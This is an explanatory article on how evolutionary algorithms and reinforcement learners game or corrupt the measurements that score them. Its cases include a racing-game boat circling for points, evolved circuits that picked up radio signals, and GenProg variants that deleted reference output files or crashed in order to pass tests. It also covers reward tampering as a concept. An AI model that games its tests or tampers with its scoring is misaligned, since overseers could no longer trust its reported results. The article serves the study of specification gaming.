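# Measurement-Apparatus Exploits Found by Evolutionary Computation and Simulated Reinforcement Learning

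## What separates corrupting a measurement from gaming a task?

In a measurement-apparatus exploit, an automated search gets a high score by interfering with or fooling whatever produces the score. Researchers have reported these exploits in evolutionary computation, which breeds solutions to a problem in imitation of natural selection, and in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They are one kind of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

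Many cases in that class involve no fault in the measurement. In one example from Krakovna and colleagues, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face, and the reward correctly reflected its height. The main catalogues mix cases with and without measurement faults. They are *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues; *AI Finds A Way* (2026), by Dharna, Lu and colleagues; and the list that Krakovna and colleagues draw on.

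### Two kinds of search

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates, which may be circuits, computer programs, robot bodies or policies for acting. It runs each candidate, measures its behaviour and turns the measurement into a score using a rule called the fitness function. It then copies the high scorers, makes small random changes to the copies, drops the low scorers and repeats the process. Lehman and colleagues compare this with horse breeding. For a legged robot, the fitness function might be the distance it walks before it falls, and the algorithm would breed from the controllers that travelled farthest, without needing to be told how walking works.

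Reinforcement learning usually adjusts one candidate where evolution keeps a crowd of them. The candidate is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, and the program that follows the policy is the agent. The agent acts, receives a reward (a number, which may be zero or negative) and acts again. The learning algorithm changes the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Dharna and colleagues describe a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The quantity that the algorithm pushes upward is the expected total reward, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out in a form equivalent to

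J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning can both exploit a measuring instrument without understanding it, because the search needs only the score from the evaluation. Suppose one variant in several hundred happens to jolt a sensor and raise its reading. An evolutionary algorithm copies that variant for the same reason it would copy a better walker, and a reinforcement-learning update strengthens the jolting action just as it would strengthen a good step. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argues that, for an agent that comes upon a programming error in its own reward function, the error is simply part of how the environment works, and using it is as valid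 as any other way of getting reward.

Selection without foresight is search that keeps and varies whatever scored well, with no model of the instrument and no plan to deceive it. Such search can find an exploit only if some action available to the candidate affects the instrument or the scoring process (which is then "within reach"), variation produces that action, and the action raises the score. Some reinforcement-learning agents do plan ahead with a model of their environment, so whether an exploit arose without foresight depends on the algorithm that found it.

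### The evaluation chain

The evaluation chain is the series of steps between what a candidate does and what the search keeps. The candidate's behaviour changes something in a world or a simulator. An instrument measures some quantity there, scoring code turns the reading into a score, and the search uses that score to select candidates.

In OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a platform on which agents played ordinary computer games, every step from action to reward was easy to identify. The agent sent key presses, and the game, running in a browser, updated its state and drew the player's score on the screen. Flash browser games each stored the score differently in memory, so OpenAI's engineers built a neural network to read the digits off the screen instead. A controlling program passed the number to the agent as reward, and the learning algorithm adjusted the policy. Standard text-recognition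 software had struggled with unusual fonts, moving backgrounds and objects that covered the digits, any of which could have caused a true score to be misread.

Four terms distinguish exploits by the link at which they enter. The test is whether the reading still depends on the measured thing in the way the designers intended.

| Term | What happens | Link that fails | Does the reading still depend on the measured thing as designed? |
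|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gaming | The instrument and the world both work as designed, but the score rewards something other than what the designers wanted | The choice of what to score | Yes |
| Simulator exploit | The candidate profits from an error in simulated physics or game code | The simulator | Yes: a correct reading of a faulty world |
| Misled instrument | The instrument is unchanged but receives an input from which it, or its reader, draws the wrong conclusion | The passage from world to instrument | No |
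| Measurement tampering | The candidate changes an instrument, reference, record or scoring process, and the score rises because of that change | The instrument, the scoring code or the stored score | No |

The fictional office-cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues use throughout their paper can illustrate nearly every kind of exploit. If its designers reward it for the amount of bleach it consumes, it may pour bleach down the drain. This is proxy gaming, because the bleach is measured correctly but is a poor stand-in for cleanliness. If they reward it for seeing no messes, it may cover the messes with opaque material, which misleads a working camera. It may also disable its own vision, which is tampering. Their story would include a simulator exploit if the robot were trained in a simulated office where a collision error lets rubbish sink through the floor. The simulated room would then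 really be clean, and the camera would correctly show it.

Under the tampering definition, the change itself must raise the score, so a robot that breaks its camera in a fall and gains nothing from it has not tampered. The definition doesn't mention purpose. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) puts more emphasis on purpose, defining tampering as an AI system manipulating multiple measurements "to create the illusion of good results". That wording suits research on detecting tampering by capable language models, but a population of evolving circuits has no aims to inspect, and the wording also covers faked inputs as well as altered instruments. Skalse and colleagues use a definition closer to the one here, in which reward tampering means corrupting the process that generates the reward, such as the sensors or the memory registers that hold the reward signal.

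### The boat that circled, and a boat that rewrites its score

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example of proxy gaming, a reinforcement-learning agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

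The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

The boat struck a target, the game registered the hit and added the points, and the learning algorithm strengthened whatever had led to them. An observer counting the hits by hand would have reached the same total. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, while OpenAI presents the experiment as part of its work with Universe, which read the score from memory for Atari games and from the screen for Flash games. The route matters little here, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a false reading by either one. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a "shaping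 reward", an extra reward that designers add to make a task easier to learn, but in their version too the fault lies in what the points were awarded for.

The pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues explain it as a correlation between the measure and the goal that holds under ordinary conditions but breaks under strong optimisation of the measure. When people try to win a boat race, for example, points and progress presumably rise together. Skalse and colleagues report that in training, the proxy and the true reward typically increase together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the effect across a wide range of environments, so the boat is not an isolated case.

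Now suppose that ramming a particular buoy at a particular angle triggers a fault that writes a large number into the memory where the game keeps the score. The boat could then raise its score without hitting a target, and an observer on the bank counting hits would get a different total from the game's counter. This is measurement tampering. Amodei and colleagues explain that any reward, even one as abstract as the score in a board game, must be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could in principle interfere with that hardware.

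In both versions, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever actions preceded a rise in the score. Ramming the buoy doesn't require a more complex policy than circling, and possibly requires a simpler one, since the boat has no reappearing targets to time.

The difference matters to researchers both when they try to fix the exploit and when they use the recorded scores. OpenAI could stop the boat from circling by awarding points for finishing position instead of targets, because circling the lagoon would then earn nothing. That change might not fix the buoy exploit, because the game may store finishing positions in the same exposed memory. The circling boat's score history remains an accurate count of points won from targets, and researchers could still use it for that, but the other boat's history is no longer a record of hits from its first collision with the buoy onward.

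A third version falls between these two, because the boat causes a false reading without altering the instrument. Smoke from the burning boat drifts across the digits on the screen, and the network that reads them mistakes a 3 for an 8. The reward is false even though the counter is correct and the network is unaltered.

### Where the boundary is in dispute

Dharna and colleagues instead divide reward hacking, their name for specification gaming, by how it is fixed. They attribute the behaviour to the reward signal if the fix generally involves changing what the agent is rewarded for, and to the learning environment if it usually involves fixing bugs there or enforcing constraints that the designers had left implicit. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environmental constraints jointly specify a task.

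Two cases that Dharna and colleagues discuss show how hard it can be to separate exploiting an environment from exploiting a reward. In a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of agents, the first version of the playground had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers fenced the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. This changed both the environment and the reward, and Dharna and colleagues say the case could easily have gone under either heading. In battles built on StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the zone in which they controlled their troops. The game's built-in opponent program, which was fairly competent, then took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues classify this as an environment exploit because the designers changed the boundary logic. They note that it would have counted as a reward exploit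 if the designers had penalised the handover instead.

Sorting cases by repair helps a builder decide where to start work, but it is an awkward way to classify what a candidate did, because the verdict can depend on a decision made afterwards. Asking whether the reading still depends on the measured thing gives the same answer whichever repair the designers choose. By that test, neither the fleeing hiders nor the StarCraft troops are a case of corrupted measurement, because the hiders really were out of sight and the troops, as far as the account goes, really did win their battles, though under another commander.

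The two tests also group the cases differently. Dharna and colleagues put the CoastRunners boat, whose score was accurate, under faulty rewards, along with a robot claw that fooled human judges into thinking it had grasped an object. The researchers who trained the claw dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. This is best described as a repair to the instrument, which doesn't fit naturally under either reward or environment. Dharna and colleagues put exploits of simulated physics under faulty environments, along with an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Lehman and colleagues likewise have one group for misspecified fitness functions and another for exploited bugs, but none for failures of measurement. Krakovna and colleagues' scheme is the closest existing one to the four terms above, because it treats poor reward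 design, deceived human evaluators, simulator bugs and reward tampering as separate problems.

A more basic objection applies to any line between tampering and gaming. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions "hackable" if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Circling the lagoon and finishing the race are such a pair, with points as one reward and race results as the other. The buoy-ramming boat fits the formula equally well, because the formula compares two rankings and has no term for a measuring instrument. The same paper also proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), any two reward functions are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank every policy alike. Disagreement between proxy and goal is therefore nearly universal, and finding it does not show which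 link produced it.

They also argue that the distinction is "somewhat imprecise" even in principle. If the description of the environment includes the effects of tampering, a designer can write a reward function that penalizes it, for example by awarding points for hits and subtracting a large penalty whenever the score memory changes without a hit. On this view, a boat that rams the buoy has exploited a reward function that lacks this penalty, so tampering is a kind of gaming.

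This seems right as a statement about the formalism. In a working experiment, though, something has to detect that the memory changed, and that detector is also an instrument, with wiring that can fail. The penalty therefore only moves the vulnerability to the detector. Whether a particular reading was true at the time is still a question of fact, which one can often settle by measuring the same quantity another way, as the observer on the bank did.

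The dependence test has its own weakness, which is that "measured thing" is ambiguous. Someone could say that the CoastRunners score was meant to measure racing ability and failed to, so the circling boat misled an instrument. On that reading, all proxy gaming would count as a failure of measurement, and the two terms would no longer be distinct. The remedy is to define the measured thing as the nearest quantity the device registers, which here is points for targets struck. The hope that points would track racing is then part of the designers' choice of what to score. This usually works when the instrument is a counter or a camera, but it is harder to apply to a human judge, because nobody built the judge to register one particular quantity.

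## How did evolved circuits come to use stray signals and laboratory instruments?

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex began evolving electronic circuits in real hardware. The evaluation chain for these circuits ran through wires, power supplies and the air of a laboratory, whereas a game's runs almost entirely through code. Some of the circuits came to depend on things nobody had counted as part of the experiment, including an oscilloscope (an instrument that draws a changing voltage on a screen) and radio emissions from nearby computers.

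*The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) distinguishes two ways to evolve a circuit. In extrinsic hardware evolution, a computer simulates every candidate and an engineer builds only the final winner. In intrinsic hardware evolution, the computer sets up each candidate on a real reconfigurable device, and instruments measure how the circuit behaves. A string of bits sets the device's many electronic switches open or closed, so a new string produces a new physical circuit almost at once.

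Intrinsic evolution avoids slow semiconductor simulations. It also lets physical effects that a simulation would leave out influence which circuits are selected. These include small differences in delay between components, how close two components are, and fluctuations on the power lines. Engineers normally design circuits so that these effects don't matter, but an evolutionary algorithm keeps a circuit that relies on them if the circuit scores well.

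### A tone detector with disconnected cells

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells a computer can reconnect. He confined evolution to a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 array of cells. The task was to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock, or a resistor and capacitor for timing, would have made this trivial, but he allowed neither. A signal crosses one cell in a few nanoseconds, while the two waves have periods of 1 ms and 0.1 ms, up to five orders of magnitude longer.

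His algorithm kept a population of 50 strings, each of 1,800 bits. To score a string, the computer configured the chip, a tone generator played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and an analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The fitness function was

fitness = (1/10) |k₁ΣI₁ − k₂ΣI₁₀|

where ΣI₁ is the sum of the integrator's readings for the five 1 kHz bursts and ΣI₁₀ is the sum for the five 10 kHz bursts. A circuit scores well if its average output differs between the tones.

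Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which differ by less than 1 percent, by experiment so that a plain connection from input to output would score zero. With both constants set to 1, the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a plain connection earned a small score. Evolution then got stuck there because no small change improved the score. This is a misled instrument in the terms of the previous section, and Thompson corrected it by calibration.

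The run took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit roughly copied its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 the last unwanted spikes had gone. The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts as the tone changed.

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson had a program pick a cell, force its output to a constant value and measure the fitness again. The program left the cell fixed if performance did not fall and released it if performance fell. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them in the top left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing another made the circuit perform much worse, although no neighbouring cell took that cell's function output as an input. Thompson suggested that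 these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

The integrator registered a real difference in output, and the oscilloscope attached to the chip throughout the run showed the same difference. The disconnected cells are an odd design, but the circuit did its task, so this was not an exploit.

The score did not require the circuit to work in other conditions or on other parts of the chip. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range to which the chip was exposed during evolution, but less well when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip, the fitness of the former best circuit fell by about 7 percent. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The experiment therefore showed that selection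 will favor any physical effect that raises the score, including effects that would not appear in a circuit diagram.

### An oscillator without capacitors

Layzell built the evolvable motherboard partly because nobody can attach a probe to the inside of an FPGA. The motherboard is a triangular grid of about 1,500 analogue switches, into which researchers plug boards of transistors or other components. They can take measurements at every point in the circuit. A computer can set all the switches in less than a millisecond. The switches are semiconductor devices that behave like small resistors, with a little capacitance and inductance, so they can contribute to a circuit's behaviour as well as connect its components.

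*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator on this board from ten transistors. An oscillator turns a steady power supply into a repeating signal. Designers normally set its timing with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so the experiment aimed to reach a precise frequency without them.

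Each candidate went through the same steps:

1. The computer set the switches and waited 5 ms for the measuring electronics to settle.
2. A rectifier measured the amplitude of the output (the size of its swings), while a frequency-to-voltage converter produced a steady voltage in proportion to the output's frequency. The converter needed a signal of more than 10 millivolts (mV) and had a range of 0 to 6 volts, with 3 volts standing for 25 kHz.
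3. The computer took 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds, a total of 2 ms.
4. Software averaged the amplitude and frequency over the samples and calculated the fitness.

The converter was there to prevent aliasing, an error in which a fast signal sampled at intervals appears to be a slower one. If the computer had sampled the raw output every 100 microseconds, a 25 kHz sine wave would have produced the same samples as a 5 kHz one. Other evolved circuits did exploit this error, including the FPGA oscillators in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), which met their fitness goal by aliasing a harmonic (a whole-number multiple) of the target frequency. They did oscillate, but at a higher frequency than the one they were credited with, which makes this a fairly clear case of a false measurement.

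The second difficulty was getting evolution started. A network of transistors oscillates only if its voltages and currents fall within narrow limits, which almost never happens in random circuits. Preliminary experiments that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of genuine oscillation would have given nearly every candidate the same score, so selection could not have favored the more promising ones. Bird and Layzell report that they had to reward output amplitude "even if the signal was just noise". A circuit that amplifies noise is at least using its transistors, and may be a few mutations closer to an oscillator than one with no output.

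The resulting fitness function has two branches:

fitness = a + k (fmin/fmax)(ftarget − |ftarget − f|), if f > 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f ≤ 60 Hz

Here a is the average amplitude, f is the average frequency, and fmin and fmax are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency samples. The ratio fmin/fmax is 1 when the frequency is constant and falls towards 0 as the frequency varies more. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target and shrinks as f moves away from it. The constant k converts frequency into voltage.

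The table works out the frequency part for some invented signals, in kHz and before multiplication by k.

| Signal at the output | f | fmin/fmax | Frequency part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, on target | 25 kHz | 1 | 1 × (25 − 0) = 25 |
| Steady, too fast | 40 kHz | 1 | 1 × (25 − 15) = 10 |
| Unsteady, a little slow | 20 kHz | 0.3 | 0.3 × (25 − 5) = 6 |
| Mains hum | 0.05 kHz | 1 | 0, because of the 60 Hz floor |

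The score does not depend on where the signal comes from, so a circuit that picks up a steady 25 kHz signal from its surroundings scores 25, the same as one that generates the signal itself.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator with a frequency within 1 percent of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 mV. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequencies, but they could not work out how the circuits did it. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. A simulated circuit that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical one did not oscillate.

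### How amplifiers became radios

Some other circuits scored highly but did not oscillate stably. On the oscilloscope, their outputs had amplitudes of only 10 to 50 mV, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits had apparently amplified radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, and that the signals had stayed stable enough during the 2 ms of sampling to earn a good score.

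The fitness function helps explain how this could happen in small steps. A circuit that amplifies stray noise beats one that puts out nothing, because the *a* in the formula counts for any signal. Its mutated copies score higher still if they amplify more or have a more sensitive input. Once the amplified signal passes 10 mV, the converter registers its frequency. The second part of the formula then favours circuits that pass on a signal near 25 kHz that holds steady for 2 ms. The circuits never have to oscillate, and the search needs no information about radio.

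A rough calculation suggests that the formula barely distinguished a good borrowed signal from a real oscillation. The frequency term contributes up to 3 volts, the value for 25 kHz. If amplitude is also added in volts, a perfectly steady borrowed signal of 50 mV would score 3.05 and a real oscillator of 100 mV would score 3.10. The borrowed signals were not perfectly steady, so they presumably scored lower. The researchers' 100 mV standard for successful runs would have excluded the radios, but the fitness function had no such threshold.

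A receiver needs an aerial and an input of very high impedance, which draws almost no current from the faint signal. In these circuits, copper tracks on the motherboard served as the aerial and led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. A simple test supported this explanation. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose when a person's hand came near, stayed up while the hand remained, and fell if the person was earthed.

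The evidence for the source of the signal is weaker. Bird and Layzell plausibly attribute it to the PCs, but neither their paper nor *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) describes a trial with the PCs switched off.

The 60 Hz floor shows that the researchers had considered stray signals. British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz, and they chose the floor so that the converter would detect oscillation and not mains hum. The precaution is curious in retrospect, because without it a steady hum would have earned only 0.05 in the units of the table, against 25 for a borrowed signal at the target frequency. The floor also left the amplitude reward in place, so a circuit that amplified mains hum still scored higher than a silent one. The researchers had guarded against aliasing with the converter and against hum with the floor, but a stray signal in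 the target range got past both.

### Was the measurement wrong?

The converter correctly measured the frequency of its input voltage, and the rectifier presumably gave the correct amplitude. A second set of instruments measuring the same output over the same 2 ms would have given the same readings. Unlike the invented boat that rams a buoy to rewrite its score, the radios produced no false number. The error was to infer from a steady output frequency that there was an oscillator on the board.

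No circuit changed an instrument, a record or the scoring code, so the radio is not a case of measurement tampering. Choosing between the remaining terms is harder. If the measured quantity is the one the converter registers most directly, the reading was correct and the case is proxy gaming, because the score rewarded a steady signal when the researchers wanted a circuit that generates one.

The 60 Hz floor counts against that reading. The researchers said they set it to make sure the converter was detecting oscillation, so they treated the device as an oscillation detector and would have regarded a response to hum as a false detection. A response to a PC's emissions is the same kind of mistake. On balance, "misled instrument" fits better because it covers an unchanged instrument whose reader draws the wrong conclusion, though counting the case as proxy gaming would not be unreasonable.

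A longer sampling period would probably have removed most of the radios, because their frequency fluctuated visibly on the oscilloscope. Shielding the board from the PCs would have been a more direct fix. Either change would have kept the reward for amplitude, which the researchers needed to get any oscillators at all.

### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

Bird and Layzell also mention earlier circuits that used an oscilloscope as a path to 0 volts and stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope. In 1998, Layzell had described one in detail, a NOT gate, which outputs high when its input is low and vice versa. The circuit had one transistor of each polarity available.

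The computer applied 100 test inputs in random order, half high and half low, and a converter card measured the output voltage five times for each. The fitness function added up the outputs for low inputs and subtracted the outputs for high ones. With a supply of 2.8 volts, a perfect gate would have scored 140,000. No useful circuit evolved for about 2,000 generations. Then a crude gate appeared, and within 50 more generations the best score was near 133,000.

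Judging from the circuit diagram, this gate should not have worked, because it had no connection to the 0-volt supply line and so no return path for current. Layzell traced the missing path through the oscilloscope, whose input had a resistance of 10 million ohms. At 2.8 volts, less than a third of a microampere flows through that resistance, but this was evidently enough. Bird and Layzell report that the gate also worked in a simulation that replaced the oscilloscope with a resistance.

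The converter card produced the score, not the oscilloscope, which was there so that a person could watch. The oscilloscope entered the evaluation chain at the first link, as part of the physical world in which the candidate behaved, and became a component of the circuit it was measuring. Both instruments showed the output correctly, and the transistors, switches and oscilloscope together did form a NOT gate.

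Of the four terms, this is closest to a mild form of proxy gaming, because the score rewarded a gate that worked on that bench with everything plugged in, while an engineer would want one that works by itself. It is not tampering, and no instrument gave a misleading reading. The dependence wasn't inevitable, since a later NOT gate, which Layzell evolved with ten transistors available and a different way of encoding the switches, did not need the oscilloscope.

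Some evolved oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. Unplugging the iron more likely sent a tiny disturbance through the power supply and knocked the circuits out of oscillation, an explanation Bird and Layzell also give. It is less likely that the circuits were drawing on interference from the iron, as the radios drew on the PCs, because when the researchers set up such a circuit again on the motherboard, it worked whether the iron was on or off.

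The same circuit failed to start if the computer set its switches in a different order. It seems to have depended on some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only one sequence produced. The circuit was oscillating when it was measured, so its score was accurate, but the fitness function did not penalize its fragility.

Evolved circuits can also come to depend on faulty equipment. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn, then head of an evolvable hardware group at NASA's Ames Research Center, described experiments in which researchers had powered circuits through a faulty wire. Repairing the wire often caused many of the most promising circuits to fail, because they had evolved with the fault present.

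### What the retellings changed

The press soon covered the radio, and some popular versions differ from the paper. The most consequential difference is the role of the oscilloscope. Salon wrote that the hum of a nearby computer went through the circuit "and into the attached oscilloscope", as if the oscilloscope had done the scoring. The measuring diagram in Bird and colleagues shows a rectifier and a frequency-to-voltage converter feeding two channels of the computer's converter card, with a separate lead to the oscilloscope. The researchers used the oscilloscope to discover that the circuits were not oscillating properly. Readers who combine Salon's version with the NOT gate story may wrongly believe that a single circuit broadcast a false signal into its own measuring device.

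Salon also reported that the circuit had "cheated" and "hacked the system". Graham-Rowe (2002), in *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, a report for New Scientist, described a circuit "turning itself into a radio receiver". Both accounts describe a single circuit as if it had designed itself. In the paper, several circuits amplified radio signals, and each evolved through mutation and selection on a score that rewarded amplification. The word "radio" also overstates what the circuits did, since nothing in the paper suggests that they could tune to a station or recover speech or music from a broadcast. Bird and Layzell put the word in quotation marks in their abstract, but not in the rest of the paper.

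Bird worked at the University of Sussex and Layzell at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol, but Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) credits their experiment to a team from Duke University. A copy of the paper on a Duke website may explain the mistake.

The researchers' own journal introduced one distortion. As first printed, the 2003 article said "We achieved this" about the aerial and the high-impedance input, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that people had built the receiver on purpose. The journal later attributed the error to late editorial changes and published a correction that restored the circuits as the subject of the sentence.

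### Could a simulation have produced the radio?

Bird and Layzell were interested in the radio more as a new sensor than as a failure of measurement. Researchers in their field used evolutionary algorithms to study how sensors evolve, mostly in simulation. Bird and Layzell argued that a simulation could not in practice produce a sensor for something its designer had left out.

The argument is that a simulation fixes the possible interactions between device and environment before evolution starts, so evolution can only choose among them. To simulate a sensor, a programmer has to write down how each kind of stimulus changes the sensor's state, and has to choose which features of the environment to include, because simulating all of them would take too much computation. A sensor counts as new when the device, not the experimenter, determines which features of the environment act as stimuli.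 Nobody designing a simulated oscillator experiment would have included the radio emissions of the computer running it.

They argue that even if a sensor is new to the simulated creature, choosing it from a finite list drawn up by someone else is a different process from turning something in the world into a signal for the first time.

They knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensors in this way. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which allowed more growth, without specifying what should grow. In about half a day he trained one system to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, and he grew others that responded to magnetism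 or acidity.

Bird and Layzell list three properties that Pask's "ear" and the evolved radio share: they exist in the physical world, their basic parts have no fixed function, and those parts respond to many kinds of stimulus. The copper tracks on the motherboard illustrate the second property. Their designer put them there to carry signals between components, but they could also serve as an aerial.

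The researchers' own simulations give the argument some support. The simulated NOT gate worked once the model included a resistance for the oscilloscope, but someone first had to know to include it. The simulated oscillator never worked, even when the model included every stray capacitance the researchers expected, so the physical circuit probably relied on something they had not expected.

The argument is strongest for effects such as radio waves, which are absent from a simulation unless someone programs them in. It is weaker as a claim that a simulation's designer controls everything that can happen there, because rounding errors or faulty collision rules can create interactions the programmer never intended. Evolution can select for those as readily as for a stray radio signal. Bird and colleagues were also more cautious in 2003, calling it an undecided and controversial question whether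 a purely computational process can generate new basic parts of this kind.

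## How have evolved programs interfered with the tests that score them?

An evolved program usually runs on the same computer as the code that scores it, so it may have access to the test's files and processes. The best-known cases come from GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolution, and from a population of self-copying programs studied by Charles Ofria of Michigan State University. Other cases involve game-playing programs and a set of rules that could rewrite one another.

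### How GenProg repairs a program

Weimer, Forrest and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Program Repair with Evolutionary Computation*, reported that GenProg could repair several kinds of defect in 11 programs. The method has three steps:

1. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests. The program already passes most of the tests but fails at least one because of the bug.
2. GenProg makes variants by copying, deleting or moving pieces of code that are already in the program, and by combining parts of two variants.
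3. It scores each variant by the tests it passes and breeds from the high scorers until some variant passes every test.

GenProg first worked on source code in the language C. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, applied the method to assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. Their fitness function was a weighted sum, which in symbols is

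fitness = w₁P + w₂N

Here P is the number of tests a candidate program passes among those the original program already passed, and N is the number it passes among those that expose the bug. The weight on N, w₂, was generally larger than the weight on P, w₁. A typical program came with five tests it already passed and one that exposed the bug. With illustrative weights of w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5, the faulty program would score 5 and a repaired one would score 10.

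Such a score gives selection little basis for preferring one candidate over another. *Automated Program Repair*, a later lecture on GenProg, reports that about 99 percent of candidates have identical test results. Successful repairs also tend to be small. Schulte and colleagues were surprised that some needed only one swap of two instructions, and the dissertation *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution* notes that every GenProg repair in one large study amounted to at most two mutations. GenProg therefore often finds a repair by trying many small changes, without a long series of improvements, and it can find an exploit the same way.

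### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

A set of tests checks only part of what a program should do. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, point out that one can always construct an incorrect program that passes an incomplete set of tests. Automated repair tools, including newer ones based on machine learning, still usually rely on tests to guide them.

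Weimer (2013) gave several examples in a conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. One early trial used a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. None of the five ordinary tests covered POST, and GenProg's repair removed POST handling altogether. With a sixth test added, GenProg produced a good repair.

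MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty program that was supposed to sort numbers. The tests checked whether the program's output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because a list with no numbers out of order counts as sorted. This is proxy gaming, because the tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

Other variants slept forever. The researchers limited each program's processor time to catch infinite loops, but a sleeping program uses almost none. The processor-time reading was correct, so this too is closest to proxy gaming. It isn't clear that these programs scored well, however. Lehman and colleagues present them as a response to the fitness function. Weimer lists them among the problems of containing GenProg's output, alongside programs that used so much memory that the operating system sometimes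 killed GenProg itself, and programs that emailed the developers so often that Amazon warned them about spam. Neither account gives the score of a program that never finishes.

Weimer also describes a less famous exploit in which the score was plainly false. GenProg was repairing PHP, a programming language with its own testing software, which the researchers had wrapped in GenProg's testing software. When a Unix program ends, the operating system packs several facts about how it ended into one number, and any software that reads the number has to separate them. The two pieces of testing software did this differently, so a program that crashed with a memory error counted as having passed, and GenProg produced a "repair" that always crashed.

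This is a case of a misled instrument, because the crashing program left the testing software unchanged but gave it an input that it misread. Selection could also favour the exploit directly, since each crashing variant itself received the false passes. To avoid such failures, Weimer advised checking, for every test, whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it.

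### The program that deleted the answers

In GenProg's clearest case of measurement tampering, each test compared a file of the candidate's output with a file of the correct output. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, although the programs were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files of correct output when it ran, which caused the test function to give perfect scores to that candidate "and to all of its peers".

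The candidate deleted the reference files that the test measured it against, and its score rose as a result. This meets the definition of tampering, but selection didn't necessarily favour the deletion. If every candidate has a perfect score, the one that deleted the files is no more likely to have offspring than one that did nothing.

Schulte and colleagues kept 40 candidates and chose each parent through a tournament that compared three candidates and selected the best. A candidate with the only top score would win any tournament it entered, so its chance of winning a given tournament would be 3 in 40, or 7.5 percent. If all 40 had the same score and ties were broken at random, its chance would be a third as high, at 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent.

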